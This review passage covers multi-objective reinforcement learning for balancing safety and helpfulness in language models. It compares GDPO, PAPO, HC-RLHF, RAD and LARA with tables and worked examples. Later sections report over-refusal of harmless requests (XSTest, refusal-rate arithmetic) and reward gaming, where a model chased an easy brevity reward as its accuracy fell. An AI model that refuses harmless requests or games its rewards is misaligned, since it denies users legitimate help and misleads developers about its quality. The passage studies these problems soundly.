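Under GRPO, an answer that is both safe and helpful gets no larger an advantage than one that is only safe. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this *reward collapse*. GDPO gives the better answer twice the advantage. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

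GDPO does not resolve a direct conflict between rewards, as the last row shows. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. They note that GDPO assigns non-zero advantages here, while GRPO assigns none. GDPO's advantages are non-zero for each reward separately, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. If two answers are helpful but harmful and the third is safe but useless, the developers still have to choose weights.

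Normalisation also hides how serious a harm is. In a group of two, harm scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 100. Rescaling across the batch does not restore the difference. This may not matter when the reward only records whether an answer has the right format, but it is a drawback for a risk signal.

Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to call software tools correctly and in a set format, and averaged the results of five runs.

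| Method | Accuracy of tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

They also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens and tested them on five benchmarks. In all 15 comparisons, the GDPO model exceeded the length limit less often than the GRPO model. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. This is good evidence for separate normalisation, but it does not fully support the paper's claim that GDPO consistently does better.

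A reward for code that runs without crashing is the closest these experiments come to a risk signal. When Liu and colleagues added it to the rewards for passing tests and staying short, the share of faulty programs from the GDPO model fell on all four coding benchmarks, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. The share of tests passed also fell, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

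### When the easier reward wins

In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by reducing the weight on brevity. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference because brevity is easier to achieve than accuracy, and the models clearly started to write longer answers again only at 0.25.

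A *gate*, which rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct, worked better. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, rewards added | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, brevity gated by correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Refusing is probably the easiest way to earn a reward for harmlessness, so a similar problem may arise with language models. A developer could make either reward depend on the other. If harmlessness counts only when the answer is helpful, a refusal earns nothing, even when the request is for a bomb recipe. If helpfulness counts only when the answer is safe, a dangerous answer earns nothing for being informative. The second option puts safety first, much like thresholded lexicographic ordering.

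### Merging the signals with one in first place

A gate ignores differences in helpfulness among answers that fail the safety test. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) propose a softer rule in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. They start from the problem that adding normalised advantages can reinforce a harmful answer. For example, a safety advantage of −0.5 and a helpfulness advantage of 1.5 sum to 1.0, so training makes the answer more likely. Lowering the weight on helpfulness makes this rarer but can't rule it out.

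Their method, *primary advantage policy optimisation* (PAPO), adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When the signs differ, it shrinks the primary advantage without reversing it:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

Here $A_{\text{pri}}$ is the advantage on the objective that comes first, $A_{\text{aux}}$ is the advantage on the other, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The researchers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, so the bracket stays positive. If safety comes first, the answer above gets $-0.5 \times (1 - \tanh 3) \approx -0.002$ instead of 1.0.

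PAPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation again. Yuan and colleagues prove that an answer with a positive primary advantage always ends up with a higher advantage than one with a negative primary advantage. They acknowledge that the final step can change the sign of an answer's advantage, but attribute this to the shift in the average, not to the second objective. A group of four answers shows why this matters for safety. An answer earns 1 point if it is safe and 1 if it is helpful, and $\alpha$ is 1.

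| Answer | Safety advantage | Helpfulness advantage | Simple sum | PAPO, before the final step | PAPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but helpful | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.002 | 0.25 |
| Harmful and unhelpful (two answers) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.78 |
| Safe but unhelpful | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.31 |

The simple sum scores the harmful but helpful answer and the safe one equally. PAPO improves on this by scoring the safe one clearly higher, but it still gives the harmful answer a positive advantage, so training encourages it. With the safety reward alone, the harmful answer's advantage would have been −0.50. The guarantee covers the order of the answers and does not ensure that training discourages every harmful one.

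If safety scores vary by degree, PAPO preserves only the distinction between answers with above-average and below-average safety scores. A very harmful but helpful answer can rank above a slightly harmful, unhelpful one. If every answer in the group is harmful, the least harmful ones count as above average.

Yuan and colleagues mostly tested PAPO with correctness ranked first. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and on tasks where the model should call tools only when needed.

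| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: within length limit | Tool use: accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.22% | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.70% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.85% | 0.25 |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.93% | 0.33 |

For these results, the model always chose its most likely next token. In a second mathematics test, where it sampled its answers, PAPO still led in accuracy, with about 60% against 52% for GRPO and GDPO. However, only 90% of PAPO's answers stayed within the length limit, compared with 97% for GRPO and 98% for GDPO. PAPO gave up some brevity for correctness, as expected of a rule that puts correctness first.

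The researchers prioritised safety in one set of tests, on two models that answer questions about images. They report that their method scored highest on safety among the methods compared, and highest or close to it on helpfulness. The comparison included a version of Safe RLHF for images but not GDPO, so it gives little evidence about whether the merging rule made the difference.

PAPO can also merge advantages token by token, using a separate estimate of each objective's future reward. If an answer contains a useful explanation followed by one dangerous sentence, this version can in principle encourage the explanation and discourage the dangerous sentence, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one advantage.

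### Beyond a limit on average harm

Safe RLHF tries to keep a model's average harm score below a limit but doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a test on data held back from training and releases a model only if the test shows with high confidence that the model meets the limit. The paper reports that HC-RLHF models were also more helpful and less harmful than those from Safe RLHF.

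Such a test needs a lot of data when the limit is strict. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 test prompts, its developers can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful answers is below about 3%. The guarantee also depends on the cost model's accuracy and on how closely the test prompts resemble those of real users, and the limit still applies only to the average.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of the starting model. Their ideal is *first-order stochastic dominance*. If one ranks each model's answers from least to most costly, the new model's cost should be no higher at any point in the ranking. Their method is *risk-sensitive alignment via dominance* (RAD), and it requires

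$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\ 0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

Here $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the costs at percentile $q$ for the starting model and the new one, $w$ sets how much each percentile counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. If $w$ gives weight only to the worst answers, the formula measures improvement in the tail, much like CVaR.

Because it takes a maximum, this formula counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose every answer from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new model's cost is −12 on 95% of answers and 100 on the other 5%. With equal weights, the integral is $0.95 \times 12 = 11.4$, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the worst answers have become far worse. The average cost is −6.4, so this model would fail a limit of −10 on the average. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is therefore looser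 than the corresponding limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if no percentile gets worse, and that such deteriorations typically approach zero as training goes on.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, and each method was run three times. A cost model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

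| Method | Share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, weight on the worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, three curves that rise towards the worst answers | 96% |
| RAD, weight rising in a straight line | 94% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, a single percentile | 88% |

Two of the seven RAD versions gave fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper says that RAD models consistently gave more. The CVaR version did best, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Three of the versions that emphasise bad answers were safer than Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

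### Setting the trade-off when the model answers

All of these methods change the model's parameters, so a developer who wants a stricter limit has to train again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and controls which of its answers the user sees. LARA scores each answer by its reward minus a weighted cost, $r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$. If a detailed answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a careful one has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, the careful answer scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

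LARA finds $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts:

1. The unchanged model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, the algorithm weights each answer in proportion to $\exp\big((r - \lambda c)/\beta\big)$ and calculates the average cost.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if this cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.

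The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so the search is quick. When a user asks a question, the model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N*. This only approximates the proportions in step 2, so the average cost may differ slightly from the limit. In tests on two models with about 3 billion parameters each, however, values of $\lambda$ below the chosen one pushed the average cost over the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

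Best-of-N with LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF did better. LARA therefore suits developers who need to change the limit often or cannot retrain, but they have to generate $N$ answers for each one they show.

The effect of changing $\lambda$ also depended on the judge. It was clear with reward and cost models, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, hardly changed even with $\lambda$ at 0. Across all methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini combines the two qualities into one overall judgement. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models may also respond to differences that matter little to a reader. Human ratings could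 help decide between these explanations.

Another approach trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method of this kind, MO-ODPO, often gave answers with similar scores under different weights. They added a training term that makes an answer more likely under the weights that produced it than under others, and reported that this gave the weights better control over the answers.

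### Over-refusal and the apparent ceiling

A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Less extreme models may still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from questions like this. Llama 2's largest chat model, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of the test's safe questions outright.

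Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a model refuses 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It refuses 99 dangerous requests and 495 harmless ones.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and helpfulness on a version of Llama 3. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training only on safety data raised the share of harmless answers from 46.73% to 90.38%, but cut the model's win rate for helpfulness from 50.00% to 35.90%. Training only on helpfulness data raised the win rate to 68.32%, but cut the share of harmless answers to 30.00%.

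The researchers then had the model write 16, 32 or 64 answers per prompt, so that they could train on better examples. When they trained on both kinds of data together, the harmless share exceeded 99%, but the win rate stayed at 53% to 54% however many answers they drew. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of the answers had the lowest helpfulness score. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts limit the win rate. If a prompt asks only for something dangerous, no answer can be both very helpful and safe, so drawing more answers doesn't help.

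Their method, MORA, rewrites such prompts. A language model combines a dangerous request with a harmless one, and MORA keeps the versions to which the model being trained gives both good and bad answers. For example, the question about poisonous gas might become a pool cleaner's question about which chemicals to store apart. For each version it keeps, MORA uses a helpful, safe answer as the better example and an answer that breaks the safety requirement as the worse one. The table compares methods that trained Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness together.

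| Method | Harmless answers | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| Averaging the parameters of separate models | 60.38% | 67.32% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| RSDPO-W, which selects training pairs | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

These results show that training data can move the measured front, so a trade-off between two trained models is not fixed. They are weaker evidence that the prompts alone cause the ceiling, because MORA changes the choice of answer pairs as well as the prompts. In the test that varied the amount of rewritten data, the researchers added it to a fixed set of safety data, so the total amount of data also grew.

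The benchmarks also leave out the hardest cases. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model could score well on both by refusing whatever sounds dangerous and answering everything else. Detecting over-refusal would require harmless requests that sound dangerous. No training data can remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when a user plainly asks for a bomb recipe.

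### Do several signals make the reward harder to game?

A reward model only estimates what people want, so answers may get worse if training pushes its score too high, a problem known as *over-optimisation*. Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in 2023 for rewards made of several parts, using a small dialogue task. Each part had a point beyond which higher scores went with lower quality, and this point depended on how the parts were correlated. They therefore used constraints with learned multipliers to stop the model from pushing any part's score past that point. For harmlessness, this would mean giving no further reward once higher scores come mainly from refusals. But developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to find that point, and they rely on reward models because they lack one.

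Later experiments suggest that adding a signal can create a new way to game the reward. When Yuan and colleagues added rewards for correctness and brevity and trained Qwen3-8B with PPO, an older algorithm, the model went from solving 17 of 30 problems in the 2024 AIME to solving 7, while more of its answers met the length limit, which was the easier reward to earn. With sampled answers, its accuracy fell less, from 50.7% to 41.3%. Separate scores made this visible, since a single total might have risen throughout.

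Separate signals also don't help if the judge shares their errors. In the RAD experiments, the cost model both supplied the training signal and judged the answers. Chittepu and colleagues ran a second test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9%, and tied on the rest. This lead is much less decisive than it may appear from the first test, where 97% of answers were safe against 93%, a reduction of more than half in the share of unsafe answers.

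### Agents that use tools, and what developers disclose

An agent that can send messages or delete files can do harm through its actions, even if everything it writes is polite. The tool-use experiments do not measure this harm. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct calls in the right format, and Yuan and colleagues rewarded correct answers with few calls. Fewer calls mean fewer chances to cause damage, but a single call can erase a database. A risk reward would need to score what each call does, for example by penalising irreversible changes in a simulated system. Developers could then gate the task reward or put the risk signal first with PAPO. They would still face the problems of choosing a baseline and of harms the penalty misses, as with impact penalties in grid worlds.

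Developers have published some details of how they combine rewards. Meta gave both the switching rule and the exact cut-off for Llama 2. Yuan and colleagues cite Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of gating, and Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses GRPO without division by the standard deviation. An outsider can't tell from these last two details how much helpfulness a developer would give up to avoid a given harm. They would also need to know the weights or limits, what the harm score counts, and how often the finished model refuses harmless requests.
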